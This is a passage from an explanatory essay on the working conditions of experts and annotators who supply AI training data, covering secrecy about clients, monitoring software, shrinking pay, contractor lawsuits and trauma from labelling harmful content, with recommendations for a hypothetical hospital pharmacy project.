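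Secrecy of this kind serves a fair aim, protecting developers' plans, but it also weakens consent. A pharmacist might be willing to help a hospital system but not to help an insurer's software reject claims, and can't make that choice without knowing who the client is. Secrecy may also make the answers worse, because a nurse and a patient at home need different levels of detail, and the writer has to guess which of them will read the answer.

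Contracts can also keep experts from getting credit for their work. One Mercor agreement let people say little more than that they provided expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Under those terms, a specialist who spent six months on dosing questions couldn't describe the work to a future employer, and a hospital couldn't find that specialist to ask about an odd answer. Experts should still be able to choose whether to be credited, since some award-winning producers and directors who do this work prefer not to mention it, and a named expert may worry about lawsuits.

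### Monitoring and falling pay

Mercor's contractors had to install a program called Insightful, which timed their work to the second and monitored what they did on their computers. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects in which the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Katya's third project was harder than her first and paid $8 an hour less. Some contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle", according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*.

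The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers cheating, by which they mean using AI. They have a real interest in this because they sell the work as verified human expertise. But pressure seems to have encouraged some of the cheating. A retail expert whose time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half switched Insightful off and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

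A television writer, Chris, did the opposite and worked unpaid with the timer off to look faster. In both cases the developer's records would be wrong, because they would list the retail expert's task as human-written and understate the hours Chris worked. Bad working conditions can therefore make the documentation of human input inaccurate, as well as harm the people who supply it.

### Why experts take the work

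Most of these workers need the money. Chris had no other income at the time, and Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, was grateful for the job at first even though it troubled her. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza wrote that with luck and the right expertise, "you can make decent money". Katya also enjoyed the work itself. She found the models interesting and said her first project felt like having a real job.

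Many of these workers know that they may be helping to replace themselves. *Futurism* reported that one video editor joked to friends, "I'm training AI to take my job someday." Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, found that the model had incorporated her corrections within about a week, according to *Human Resources Director*. She has since left for a job in sales.

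People who freely choose a job can still have little power to bargain over its terms. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. An expert with a secure hospital post could walk away from such terms. These accounts come from workers whom journalists chose to interview, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is, but complaints about short notice and shrinking deadlines appear in several reports.

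Former workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025, and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly treated them as independent contractors and so underpaid them. US minimum wage and overtime rules protect employees but not genuine contractors. Scale AI said that it complied with the law and would defend itself.

### Exposure to harmful material

Annotators who label material for a moderation filter have to read what the filter is meant to block. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm for OpenAI, taking home roughly $1.30 to $2 an hour. Several said the work had scarred them and the counselling was inadequate. Sama said it had offered individual and group sessions. It ended its contract with OpenAI early.

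Sama also employed people in Nairobi who moderated posts for Facebook. One former moderator sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and more than 180 others brought a second case the next year. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there, although it has no office in the country. That December, the Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. All of them were taking part in the legal action, so the figure doesn't give the rate among all moderators, but it is too large to be explained by a few unusually sensitive people. Meta said that it requires its contractors to provide counselling, on-site support and private healthcare, and that it blurs some images.

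Hiring better-qualified people has not solved the problem. In another January 2025 lawsuit, six workers alleged that disturbing tasks for Scale AI had harmed them psychologically. Scale AI replied that it gives advance notice of sensitive content and lets people opt out at any time. According to *Human Resources Director*, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, rated answers from Google's AI products through a contractor and had to flag violent and sexually explicit material that neither her job description nor her training had mentioned. She was expected to finish each task within ten minutes.

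The pharmacy has the same problem on a smaller scale. Four pharmacists labelled 5,000 answers for its filter, including some about lethal doses, and a pharmacist may well have lost a patient or relative to one. The hospital should describe the material before anyone agrees to read it, divide the worst of it among several people, and let them stop without giving a reason. It should pay them for their time, including time spent on instructions and on recovering from a distressing batch.

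It should also tell every pharmacist who writes sample answers which company will train on those answers and whether that company may reuse them for other customers. It must do this before training starts, because a pharmacist who objects later can have an answer deleted from the files but not from the model.
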